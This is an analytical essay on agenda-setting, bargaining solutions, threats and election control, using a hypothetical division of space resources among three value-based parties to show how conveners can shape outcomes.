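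Committees in the US House have more power to block bills in practice than they do under the rules. A committee can normally stop a bill by doing nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House*. But 218 members, a majority of the House, can bring the bill to the floor by signing a discharge petition.

Shepsle and Weingast had already suggested why majorities seldom bother. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee may negotiate a compromise. In the conferences they examined from 1981 to 1983, almost all the negotiators came from the committees that had handled the bill. A committee that lost control of a bill on the floor could therefore still let it die in conference. If the negotiators agreed, each chamber had to accept or reject their version without amendment. This power can also let a committee frustrate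 a new majority, since policy may not change until the committee's membership does.

Cox and McCubbins reply more simply that overriding a gatekeeper takes too much time and effort. They consider the idea that any majority can extract any bill a useful theoretical benchmark but a poor description of Congress. In a later chapter of *Setting the Agenda*, they add that blocking can also hurt the party, especially when the public cares about the issue.

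Shepsle and Weingast wrote in 1987 that bills forced out of committee almost never became law. But in recent years, discharge petitions have helped three measures become law, including one requiring the release of the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule*. These are still exceptions, and a question about distant galaxies might not attract the same attention.

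The best evidence that gatekeeping happens in practice comes from state legislatures. Researchers usually cannot tell which policies a gatekeeper is protecting, because they have little information about bills that never reach a vote. In *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, Thieme (2021) used records from Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where lobbying organisations' positions are on file even for bills that die early, and found substantial evidence of gatekeeping. The evidence suggested that the majority party was responsible in the Iowa House and the Wisconsin Assembly, but the data could not show whether parties were responsible in the other chambers.

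### Drawing the proposer by lot

A group could also avoid giving anyone a permanent monopoly on proposals. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a procedure in which a randomly drawn member proposes a division and the others vote on it without amendment. If the proposal fails, there is another draw.

Suppose Builders, Preservers and Devotees divide 100 units by majority vote. They are fully patient, meaning they value a unit in a later round as much as one now, and their behavior does not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The proposer's share follows in three steps.

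1. If a proposal fails, each party has the same chance of proposing next. The parties are otherwise alike and will eventually divide all 100 units, so each can expect 33⅓ on average.
2. A party will therefore accept an offer of 33⅓ or more.
3. The proposer needs one other vote. It offers 33⅓ to one party, chosen at random, gives the third party nothing and keeps 66⅔.

This result is consistent with the expectation in the first step, because each party is equally likely to get 66⅔, 33⅓ or nothing, an average of 33⅓.

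The proposer keeps more when the parties are impatient. If they value a unit in the next round at 0.9 of a unit now, one of them will settle for 30 and the proposer keeps 70. In Baron and Ferejohn's general formula, with an odd number *n* of members who discount the next round by a factor δ, the proposer keeps 1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*) of the total, which is more than half for any *n*.

The lottery restrains the proposer because anyone who rejects an offer might get to make the next one. If the setter could make only one offer, and rejecting it left everyone with nothing, the setter could take almost all 100 units. The lottery also treats the parties equally before the draw. But a division of the galaxies may happen only once, and risk-averse parties would prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble that could leave them with nothing.

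Other rules can shrink the proposer's advantage. *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative* examines a version in which a member whose proposal fails cannot propose again until everyone else has had a turn. The proposer's share is smaller under this rule, even when everyone is fully patient. Allowing amendments can force the proposer to satisfy more members. Under unanimity, a fully patient proposer would have to split the total equally, with 33⅓ for each of the three parties.

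### A single package under threat of a race

Suppose a coalition of powerful states and AI companies drafts a charter for space and asks a large assembly of parties to approve it by majority vote, with no amendments. The main question is what percentage of reachable resources a central authority should control. The coalition would run the authority and wants the figure as high as possible, while the median party wants 50%. If the assembly rejects the charter, there are no rules and everyone races to claim what they can.

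If a race is equivalent to 0% on this scale, and preferences are symmetric, the coalition can get 100%. If an earlier treaty already put 30% under shared control and would stay in force, the coalition could get only 70%, and if the treaty covered 45%, only 55%. Even a modest interim treaty could therefore greatly reduce the coalition's leverage, so the coalition would have a reason to oppose one. In Romer and Rosenthal's town the law sets the fallback, but here the setter might be able to make the fallback worse.

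A race could also be worse than 0%, because it might waste resources or lead to war. Then, as with the dilapidated bridge, the assembly might approve a charter that every party outside the coalition thought went much too far.

Much of this depends on the coalition having a monopoly on proposals. If any other group could put 50% to a vote, 50% would win. Romer and Rosenthal point out that those who want less than the setter have good reason to organise, though this may be expensive. They leave open whether competition to be the setter would bring the outcome all the way back to the median.

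The coalition would also need to know what the parties want. Suppose the median party's ideal is equally likely to be 40%, 50% or 60%, and the fallback is 0%. An offer of 80% is sure to pass. An offer of 100% fails if the ideal is 40%, so it gets the coalition only about 67% on average. A coalition that cares only about the average would offer 80%. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) studies a related problem, in which the setter does not know who will turn out to vote.

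The assumption that the coalition will refuse to make another offer is harder to satisfy. If the assembly rejected 100%, the coalition would face the race too, and would presumably rather come back with 60% than let it start. Parties who expect a second offer have good reason to turn down the first. The coalition's threat to make no second offer is much more believable just before a deadline it cannot move, such as the launch of the first probes. Ali and colleagues' results suggest that extra rounds of voting before the deadline would not help the assembly.

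A charter would probably cover many issues, so there might be no single median party to satisfy. The coalition could then choose which majority to please. In the earlier version of the race, the Builders get 40 units and the Preservers and Devotees get 10 each. An outside convener with one offer to make could give the Preservers and Devotees 11 units each, give the Builders nothing and keep 78. The offer would pass by two votes to one.

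But the Builders might start the race anyway. In a town, residents who vote against a tax still have to pay it. A vote about space would need similar enforcement, or the convener would have to offer at least 40 units to the Builders as well. The setter model therefore applies best where an authority can already make the losers comply, and the charter may be meant to create that authority.

Temporary rules, which Forethought favours, would raise the same problem each time they expired. Romer and Rosenthal discuss a 1976 bill in the US Congress that would have required legislators to reauthorise government programmes at least every five years. They warn that the prospect of losing a valued programme could help its agency win a larger budget. If a temporary ban on claiming galaxies simply lapsed, whoever drafted its replacement would have the same advantage as the agency. If the ban instead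 continued until the parties agreed on something else, the threat of a lapse would disappear, but anyone who liked the ban would only need to block a vote on a replacement.

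## Setting the fallback in bargaining

When one party can make a single offer, a bad fallback helps that party. If the parties negotiate over a whole package and no single party controls the proposals, the fallback helps whoever would do best without a deal.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to gain from a negotiation. John Nash had worked out an answer as an undergraduate, for a course in international economics, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994). The model gives each person a utility scale, which assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Nash then set four conditions for a solution:

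- Changing the units or the zero point of someone's utility scale makes no difference to the agreement.
- No available outcome is better for both people than the agreement.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- If some options disappear but the agreement is still available, it remains the agreement.

Only one rule satisfies all four, which is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two people's gains over the fallback. Later writers extended the rule to more parties and to unequal bargaining weights. If party *i* gets utility *uᵢ* from the agreement and *dᵢ* from the fallback, and has weight *wᵢ*, the parties choose the available outcome that maximises

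(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)^*w*ₙ

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter objects such as a pen, a bat and a toy. Bill gains 12 on his utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The gains need not match, because Nash's solution does not depend on comparing one person's utility with another's. If the two can also pay each other, and value money in proportion to the amount, they make equal profits.

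Builders, Preservers and Devotees also value resources in proportion to the amount they get. With equal bargaining weights, each therefore gets its fallback plus a third of whatever a failure to agree would waste. The race for space would leave them with 40, 10 and 10 units and waste another 40, so an agreement gives each party 13.3 units more than its fallback.

| Who bargains | Fallback | Builders | Preservers | Devotees |
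|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40, 10, 10 | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Builders and Preservers, ignoring the Devotees' claim | 40, 10 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Builders and Preservers, leaving the Devotees 10 units | 40, 10 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| All three | 70, 5, 5 | 76.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

The Builders and Preservers each gain 11.7 units by shutting out the Devotees, even if they leave the Devotees the 10 units a race would have given them. The Preservers and Devotees would gain more by shutting out the Builders and taking 50 each, but the Builders could respond by starting the race, so exclusion works best against a party with little power to retaliate.

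In the last row, the Builders have become better at racing. Their fallback has risen by 30 units and the others' have fallen by 5 each, which raises the Builders' share of the agreement by 23.3. In general, with three equally weighted parties, a party gets 2 more units for every 3 it adds to its own fallback, and 1 more for every 3 by which it lowers another party's fallback.

The Nash solution is neutral between the parties. If the Builders and Devotees swapped fallbacks, they would swap shares. It also avoids judging whose satisfaction matters more. But this neutrality applies only to gains over the fallback, so if the Builders are 30 units ahead in the fallback, they will be 30 units ahead in the agreement. Nash took the parties and a point of "no cooperation" as given.

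A convener can also favour a party through bargaining weights. If the Builders had half of the total weight and the others a quarter each, the race fallback would lead to a 60–20–20 split.

### A solution that depends on each party's best option

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's condition about disappearing options and derives a different solution for two parties. Each party's ideal is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than in the fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves both parties the same fraction of the way from their fallback to their ideal, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

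Suppose the Builders and Preservers have 100 units to divide and will get nothing without a deal. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 each. Then suppose the convener rules out any deal that gives the Preservers more than 50. The Nash solution is still 50–50. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each side could get, which is now 100 for the Builders and 50 for the Preservers, so it gives the Builders 66.7 and the Preservers 33.3. This cuts the Preservers' share by a third, even though the convener removed only options that neither solution would have chosen.

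Another weakness of the Nash solution is that a party can lose when its own opportunities improve. Kalai and Smorodinsky noticed this, and *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* describes it. Suppose two parties score each plan from 0 to 100 and would both score the fallback 0. They can choose plans that score 0–100, 75–75 or 100–0, or draw lots among them. The Nash solution is 75–75. If somebody adds a plan that scores 100–70, the second party can now do better for almost any score of the first party. Yet the new plan becomes the Nash solution, and the second party's score drops from 75 to 70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both parties' scores would rise to about 77.

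A convener can manipulate both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions, one by removing options and the other by adding them. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no solution satisfying the other standard conditions can prevent both kinds of manipulation.

### Possible fallbacks for the future

The table shows how five fallbacks would work in the three-party example, using the Nash solution with equal weights. The wealth figures are invented.

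| Fallback | Value to Builders, Preservers, Devotees | Agreement | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares match present wealth | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 | The rich |
| First possession, after a wasteful race | 40, 10, 10 | 53.3, 23.3, 23.3 | The fastest |
| Equal shares for each party | 33.3 each | 33.3 each | Parties with few members |
| A random dictator, with equal chances | 33.3 each | 33.3 each | Parties that don't mind risk |
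| No use at all | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | Preservers |

Only first possession wastes anything, so it is the only fallback that leaves the parties something to bargain over. Whoever chooses one of the other fallbacks has already chosen the division. Real parties would probably still find some worthwhile trades starting from that division, since they may want different places or different kinds of resources.

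Present holdings are a less neutral fallback than they may seem, because hardly anyone holds anything beyond Earth. Somebody has to decide how holdings on Earth translate into claims beyond it, and dividing those claims in proportion to wealth is only one possibility.

Equal shares also need a definition. If eight out of ten people are Builders, equal shares for each person would give the Builders 80 units instead of 33.3.

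With a random dictator, one party drawn by lot decides everything. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) considers this fallback for bargaining between moral theories, where a failure to agree cannot be observed. The three parties in the example are indifferent to risk, so a one-third chance of 100 units is worth 33.3 to each of them. A party that dislikes risk would do worse. Suppose two parties have equal chances of becoming dictator. One is indifferent to risk, and the other's utility is the square root of its share, so an even chance of 100 units is worth only a certain 25 to it. The Nash solution gives the cautious party about 37 units and the other party 63.

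### When the parties bargain

Forethought notes that the parties' power and their fallback can change over time. If the Builders expect their fallback to rise from 40 to 70, they have a reason to stall, and the Preservers and Devotees have just as strong a reason to hurry.

The date can also matter because people's wants change as they get richer. Suppose the Builders are bargaining over 100 units with the Villagers, who mostly want comfortable lives on Earth. The Villagers get 20 points of utility from each of their first 5 units and 1 point from each unit after that. The Builders get 1 point from every unit. If both sides would get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives the Villagers 5 units and the Builders 95.

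Now suppose they wait until economic growth has given the Villagers those 5 units, which they will keep whatever happens. Both sides now get 1 point from each of the other 95 units, so they split them equally. The Villagers finish with 52.5 units and the Builders with 47.5. The rule and the preferences are the same as before, so a convener could move 47.5 units from one side to the other just by choosing the date.

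Bargaining early would probably mean trading claims to resources that nobody has reached yet, much as investors trade options and futures. Forethought also points out that people don't yet know what they would value after long reflection. They may therefore be more willing to accept a widely endorsed method of reflection now than after seeing where their own reflection leads.

### Threats

A race for space is an ordinary fallback if the parties would race whenever talks failed. A threat, by contrast, is a commitment to do something harmful that a party would otherwise have no reason to do. Ellsberg argued in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) that carrying out a threat is usually harmful to the threatener or irrational, so the threatener has to make the threat plausible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many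 of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Nash's original model left out threats by assuming that neither person could affect the other without consent. Nash (1953) dropped this assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) describe the later model as having two stages. The parties first choose their threats independently, and the outcome of carrying out both threats becomes the fallback. The parties then reach the Nash solution for that fallback.

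Suppose the Builders and Preservers have 100 units to divide. Without threats, the fallback gives the Builders 50 and the Preservers 30. The Builders can threaten to strip-mine areas that the Preservers want to protect. If they carried out this threat, the Preservers would lose 25 units and the Builders 5. The Preservers can threaten to sabotage the Builders' launch sites. If they carried out this threat, the Builders would lose 15 units and the Preservers 5.

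| Who makes a threat | Fallback (Builders, Preservers) | Agreement (Builders, Preservers) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50, 30 | 60, 40 |
| Builders only | 45, 5 | 70, 30 |
| Preservers only | 35, 25 | 55, 45 |
| Both | 30, 0 | 65, 35 |

Each side does better by making its threat, whatever the other does, so both threaten and the Builders get 65. The parties then agree, so neither carries out its threat. But if they failed to agree for a reason the model leaves out, such as a misunderstanding, they would lose 70 units between them instead of 20.

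Each side gets half of the 100 units, plus or minus half the gap between the two fallbacks, so it benefits from harming its own fallback if doing so harms the other side's more. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) generalises this by splitting any two-person game into a cooperative part, in which both players want the largest total, and a competitive part, in which one's gain is the other's loss. In the example, the cooperative part gives each side 50 and the competitive part moves 15 from the Preservers to the Builders.

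John Harsanyi explained in the seminar with Kuhn and colleagues that such games require players who can make irrevocable threats. Without that commitment, neither side in the example would want to spend 5 units on doing damage once talks had failed. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, studied a version without commitment and got different results. However, Abreu and Pearce found that a reputation for stubbornness can have much the same effect as commitment. If there is even a small chance that each party is the kind that never backs down, a party can get almost all of its share from Nash's model by pretending to be that kind, demanding that share every time and carrying out its threat while it waits. This result assumes that the parties can sign enforceable contracts.

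Forethought worries most about threats that someone carries out. Suppose these use up 1% of all resources. If the bad things they create matter as much as equally large good things, the future loses 2% of its value. But if the bad things matter 100 times as much, they outweigh everything good that the other 99% could produce. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves.

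### Who decides what counts as a threat?

Existing law restricts some threats. The Vienna Convention provides for voiding treaties signed under duress, as *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* notes, and most countries prohibit blackmail. But Forethought observes that legal systems have not drawn a line that rules out every threat to destroy value, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

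A ban on threats is an agenda decision, because it removes some possible fallbacks. In the example, banning both threats would leave the Builders with 60 units. Banning sabotage but allowing strip-mining as lawful development would leave them with 70, and banning environmental damage but not sabotage would leave them with 55. Each side could sincerely describe its preferred version as a ban on threats.

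The line between harming somebody and refusing to help is similarly hard to draw. If the Builders withhold a cure or a propulsion system until the Devotees concede something, they might be making a threat or just bargaining hard. Forethought is less concerned about withholding than about threats of harm, because causing harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. Today's laws also offer less protection against withholding.

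If a majority wrote the ban, it might define harm to suit itself. Forethought warns that majorities can prohibit things that minorities value but the majority doesn't particularly value, citing laws against psychedelic drugs. A majority that found the Devotees' worship offensive could classify it as a harm, and the Devotees would then have to make concessions to be allowed to worship again.

Another approach lets parties make threats but gives the threats less influence over the result. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the forum writer Diffractor suggests calculating the agreement from "kinder fallback points" and says the problem is still open.

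### Should the fallback reflect power?

The main argument for a fallback based on power is that the agreement has to last, and builders who can get 40 units by racing won't keep to equal thirds. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that bargains are "necessarily weighted by power", however much people would like everyone to have an equal say.

But this doesn't justify giving the Builders 53.3 units, since anything above 40 would keep them in. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, distinguish between what a party gets while nobody acts and what it could get by leaving. In their model, parties subtract what they get while nobody acts before dividing the gains, while what a party could get by leaving only sets a minimum on its share. Suppose deadlock is worth nothing to anyone, perhaps because each party values only what it securely owns, and the race starts only if somebody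 walks out. The parties would then share equally unless someone could do better by leaving. Since the Builders could get 40 units by leaving, they would get 40 and the others 30 each.

The same race is therefore worth 53.3 units to the Builders if it starts automatically when talks stall, but 40 if they have to start it themselves. A convener could make a large difference just by keeping the talks open.

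Groups can also walk out together. Suppose deadlock does lead to the race, so the agreement gives the Builders 53.3 units and the Preservers and Devotees 23.3 each. Suppose also that the Preservers and Devotees could secure 40 units between them by leaving together. This option doesn't change the agreement, because they already get 46.7 between them. If they could secure 50, the agreement would have to give them 25 each and the Builders 50.

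Sometimes no agreement among all the parties can survive. In an example by Vohra and Ray, three identical countries share the benefits of reducing pollution. Each gets about 2.67 if they all act separately and 3.46 if they all cooperate. But a country that leaves while the other two keep cooperating gets about 3.50. The three countries cannot all get that much, so full cooperation breaks down even though they would all prefer it to acting separately. A fallback that matches each party's real power would not solve this problem.

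The main argument against a power-based fallback is that it rewards seizure. The Builders would gain 23.3 units by moving the fallback from 40–10–10 to 70–5–5, so they would be willing to spend almost that much on faster ships or early claims before the talks began. The others would have similar reasons to spend resources on defense. A party with no power would also have a fallback of zero, and might not be invited to the talks at all.

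The parties could reduce the incentive to grab more by basing the fallback on what each held on a past date, since nobody can change what they held then. But they would have to agree on the date, and each would prefer one when it was relatively strong. They would also need some way to hold a party to the agreement if it later became powerful enough to ignore it.

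## Adding, removing and splitting options and parties

A convener can also change the result by changing the list of options, even if no voter changes their mind. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every option the voter places below it. Suppose five delegates are choosing between plans A and B, and somebody then adds plan C. Before C is added, three delegates prefer A and two prefer B, so A wins by 3 points to 2.

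| Ranking | Delegates | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five delegates still prefer A. C cannot win, because everyone ranks it below B. But B's supporters rank C above A, so each of them now gives B two more points than A, while each of A's supporters still gives A only one more point than B.

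The same trick works against much larger majorities. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that adding enough copies of B, each slightly less popular than B, will overturn any Borda lead if at least one voter prefers B. If 99 delegates prefer A and one prefers B, adding 99 copies lets B win by 9,901 points to 9,900.

### Vote splitting

Under plurality voting, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Adding a similar option hurts the original by splitting its supporters. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones*, 62 voters prefer one option and 38 prefer another. If someone adds a near-copy of the first option, the 62 voters might split 28 to 34 between the two versions, and the other option would win with 38 votes.

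Something like this may have happened in Oregon's 1934 election for governor, which Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, ahead of Zimmerman with 95,519 and Dunne with 86,923. The totals don't prove that Martin would have lost to either of them alone, since some of Zimmerman's supporters might have preferred Martin to Dunne.

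The economist Nicolaus Tideman once won a grade school election after nominating his opponent's best friend, who split the opponent's vote. Berker and colleagues point out that similar options are even easier to produce when the options are drafts of a text, so the same tactic could be used in a vote on a charter for space.

### Rules that resist clones

In 1987 Tideman proposed a test for this kind of manipulation. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group, or whether any particular option outside it wins. The Borda count and plurality both fail this test. In the Borda example, B and C are clones, and removing C makes A win instead of B.

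Instant-runoff voting passes this test. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to each voter's next choice. When the votes are 28, 34 and 38, the option with 28 is eliminated first and its ballots move to its near-copy, which wins 62 to 38.

Of the well-known rules Tideman checked, only this one passed, according to *Cloning in Elections* (2014). But it can eliminate a Condorcet winner, so Tideman devised another rule, ranked pairs. It takes the majorities between pairs of options from largest to smallest, and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The option at the top of the resulting order wins. The original version could still fail when majorities tied. In 1989 Thomas Zavist and Tideman fixed this by using one voter's ballot to break ties, which gives that voter slightly more influence than the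 others. Two other rules based on pairwise majorities, Schulze's method and Split Cycle, also pass.

Even these rules may choose a clone that most voters like less than another clone. In an example by Berker and colleagues, 12 voters rank four options, two of which, A1 and A2, are clones. A2 has the fewest first places, so instant-runoff voting eliminates it and A1 wins, although nine of the 12 voters prefer A2 to A1. One remedy is to choose among groups of clones first and then within the winning group. Berker and colleagues show how to adapt any rule that treats the options alike to work this way. But a single voter who ranks an option from outside the group between two clones can break up the group.

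This is a practical problem because exact clones are rare in large elections. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found none in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties often ran several candidates. There is also no theoretical guarantee for near-clones. Suppose 50 delegates rank three plans A, B, C, another 50 rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. B and C are exact clones, and A and B are near-clones because only one delegate ranks another plan between them.

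- If A wins, removing it should let its near-clone B win, but C beats B by 51 to 50.
- If B wins, removing it should let C win, but A beats C by 51 to 50.
- If C wins, removing it should let B win, but A beats B by 51 to 50.

So no rule that follows the majority when two options remain can treat near-clones like clones. Delemazure also tried a weaker test, which a rule passes if removing at least one of the two near-clones doesn't change the result. With four or more options, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's method can all fail that test too.

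They do better in practice. The table shows how often the result survives the removal of one of two near-clones, meaning options that at least 80% of voters rank next to each other. It also shows how often the winner would stay the same whichever one losing option was removed. In the deliberations, each member of a five-person group ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's opinions.

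| | Instant-runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish elections, near-clones | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Scottish elections, any loser | 93% | 98% | 84% | 68% |
| Deliberations, near-clones | 85% | 83% | 71% | 73% |
| Deliberations, any loser | 90% | 95% | 78% | 74% |

The Scottish figures use only the ballots that ranked every candidate, and many voters ranked just a few.

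### One seat for each value system

Independence of clones protects a vote from duplicate options, but not from duplicate voters. If each party gets an equal share, the Builders, Preservers and Devotees get 33.3 units each. If the Devotees split into two churches and the convener recognises both, each of the four parties gets 25 units, so the Devotees get 50 in total. They also have two of the four votes, enough to block any proposal that needs a majority. The Builders could respond by splitting into ten schools of thought, which would get 77 units in total.

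Splitting also benefits a group under the Nash bargaining solution with equal weights. When the fallback is a race, the Devotees get 23.3 units as one party. If they split into two parties that would each get 5 units from the race, each party gets 15, for a total of 30.

The convener could refuse to recognise new parties, or could merge parties that seem alike. The Builders and Devotees both want to settle space, so the convener might count them as a single settlement party. Equal shares would then give the Preservers 50 units and leave the Builders and Devotees with 25 each. The Devotees could fairly object that a galaxy full of flourishing societies is worth nothing to them if nobody there worships.

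Tideman's test can't settle this dispute, because whether two plans are clones depends on the other options. If the only alternative is to leave space untouched, every voter might rank the Builders' and Devotees' plans next to each other. But if somebody adds a compromise that even one voter ranks between the two plans, the plans are no longer clones.

If each party's share were proportional to its membership, parties would gain nothing by splitting, since a split adds no members. But somebody would have to decide who counts as a member, and digital minds might be able to add members by copying themselves. Assigning seats to moral theories in a moral parliament raises a similar counting problem.

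### How hard is it to rig the list?

In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied how hard it would be for the chair of an election to make a favoured candidate win by adding, removing or partitioning candidates. They assumed the chair knows how everyone will vote. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) extended the analysis to a chair who only wants to stop one candidate from winning.

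| What the chair does | Plurality | Condorcet voting | Approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds candidates to make one win | Hard | Impossible | Impossible |
| Adds candidates to stop one | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Removes candidates to make one win | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Removes candidates to stop one | Hard | Impossible | Impossible |

Condorcet voting here elects the Condorcet winner, or nobody if there isn't one. In approval voting, voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the analysis assumes their approvals don't depend on who else is running. "Easy" means a computer can quickly work out what the chair should do. "Hard" means the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

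The cycle among X, Y and Z shows why removing candidates is effective under Condorcet voting. Nobody wins when all three are running, but the chair can make X win by removing Z, Y win by removing X, or Z win by removing Y.

Hardness protects voters only if the chair can't solve the particular case. With ten optional candidates there are only 1,024 possible lists, and a computer can try them all. *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) studies small groups with many options, such as a hiring committee that draws up a shortlist from hundreds of applications. Members of such a group may know one another well enough to predict the votes. For every rule in the study, the chair could easily stop a particular candidate from winning by adding or removing others one at a time, but making a favourite win was often still hard. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent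 voting rules* (2025) reports that making a favourite win by removing candidates is hard even with six voters under Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat. *Coalition Tactics* (2026) finds that such problems are also hard when the chair adds or removes whole parties in a parliamentary election.

These results all describe worst cases. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) points to experiments in which computers often solved hard election problems efficiently on practical examples. It is also now less plausible that software agents have neither human intuition nor the power to solve such problems, which *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) sets out as one argument for relying on hardness. A capable AI adviser would need only a good list for the next election, not a method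 for every possible one.

### Dividing the options into groups

A chair can also control the result without removing any options, by deciding which ones face each other first. Suppose six delegates rank six plans. The first delegate's ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the second's is 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, and so on, with each delegate moving the previous delegate's top plan to the bottom. The chair wants plan 1 to win, although five of the six delegates prefer plan 6 to it. The chair divides the plans into two groups, and the delegates hold a plurality vote in each group, followed by a final between the winners.

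| Vote | Result |
|---|---|
| Plans 1, 2 and 4 | Plan 1 wins with 3 votes, against 2 for plan 4 and 1 for plan 2 |
| Plans 3, 5 and 6 | Plan 3 wins with 3 votes, against 2 for plan 5 and 1 for plan 6 |
| Final | Plan 1 beats plan 3 by 4 votes to 2 |

Plan 6 would beat plan 1 in the final, but it doesn't reach it because plans 3 and 5 get most of the votes in its group. The convener could make any other plan win by shifting both groups around the circle.

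*Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro, 2026) tests this method with larger numbers. Each voter's ranking starts at a random point on the circle, and the chair chooses the groups without seeing the votes. With 51 voters and 30 candidates, the chair has a 99% chance of electing any particular candidate. There is about a 92% chance that the same voters could elect any of the 30, depending only on the grouping. More candidates help the chair because the rivals of the chair's chosen candidate then split the vote further.

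De Santis and colleagues chose these circular preferences as an extreme case and don't present them as a model of real voters. Large elections usually have a Condorcet winner, as Delemazure notes. A Condorcet winner that gets through its own group can't lose the final, so to defeat it the chair would have to split its supporters' votes in the first round.

### Candidates who withdraw

Candidates, or the parties that sponsor a plan, can also change the list of options themselves. In the cycle among X, Y and Z, strategic voters choose Y when Z comes last in the voting order, which leaves the Preservers with nothing. The Preservers get 40 units if they withdraw Z, their own favourite, because X then beats Y.

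Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, showed that this problem affects practically every voting rule. Their theorem concerns elections with at least three potential candidates, in which voters may rank the candidates in any order. It combines three conditions:

- The result depends only on how voters rank the candidates who run.
- If every voter has the same favourite among those candidates, that favourite wins.
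- When everyone runs, no losing candidate could change the winner by withdrawing.

Only a dictatorship satisfies all three. One voter's favourite must win whenever all the candidates run, or all but one of them.

The third condition is strict because it forbids even changes that the withdrawing candidate would regret. A weaker version forbids only withdrawals that benefit the candidate who withdraws. If candidates always like themselves best, this version still leads to a dictatorship when they don't vote, but it allows other procedures when they do. In one example by Dutta and colleagues, three candidates vote on one another in pairs, in an order set by an outsider, who also picks the winner whenever only two of them run. No candidate gains by withdrawing, but the procedure needs the outsider to set the agenda.

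Candidates' decisions about whether to run can also leave every voter worse off. In another of Dutta and colleagues' examples, all three voters prefer D to A, yet A can win. The voters are strategic and consider the candidates in the order C, A, B, D, with the winner of each vote facing the next candidate. A wins if D stays out, but C wins if D runs, so D will stay out if D prefers A to C.

*Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) closely links these games to election control that requires the candidates' consent. A convener who can't remove a plan from the list might still persuade its sponsor to withdraw it.

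Independence of clones solves part of this problem. Berker and colleagues prove that if candidates mainly want someone from their own group of clones to win, a clone-independent rule makes it safe for all of them to run. The theorem doesn't show how often withdrawals matter. If there is a Condorcet winner and the rule elects it, no loser can change the result by withdrawing, which helps explain why ranked pairs did so well in the Scottish elections.

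### What a better rule cannot repair

A convener who uses ranked pairs can admit duplicate plans with little risk. If the menu contains a Condorcet winner, no one can gain by adding or removing plans that would lose to it, either.

But whoever chooses the options can still leave out the Condorcet winner. Equal thirds is the Condorcet winner when the other options are 60–20–20 and 20–60–20. Without it, the Devotees get 20 units however the votes are counted, because both remaining plans give them 20. A voting method also cannot make up for the missing ballots of a party that the convener never admitted, or settle whether the Devotees' two churches should have one vote or two.

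## Which moral theories get seats in a moral parliament

In a moral parliament, each moral theory gets seats in proportion to credence, or degree of belief. If the Devotees' doctrine has 20 of 100 seats and then splits between their two churches, the churches share those 20 seats, so the parliament doesn't have to decide whether they count as one party or two. But someone still has to decide that the doctrine deserves 20 seats rather than 5 or none.

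### Deciding under moral uncertainty

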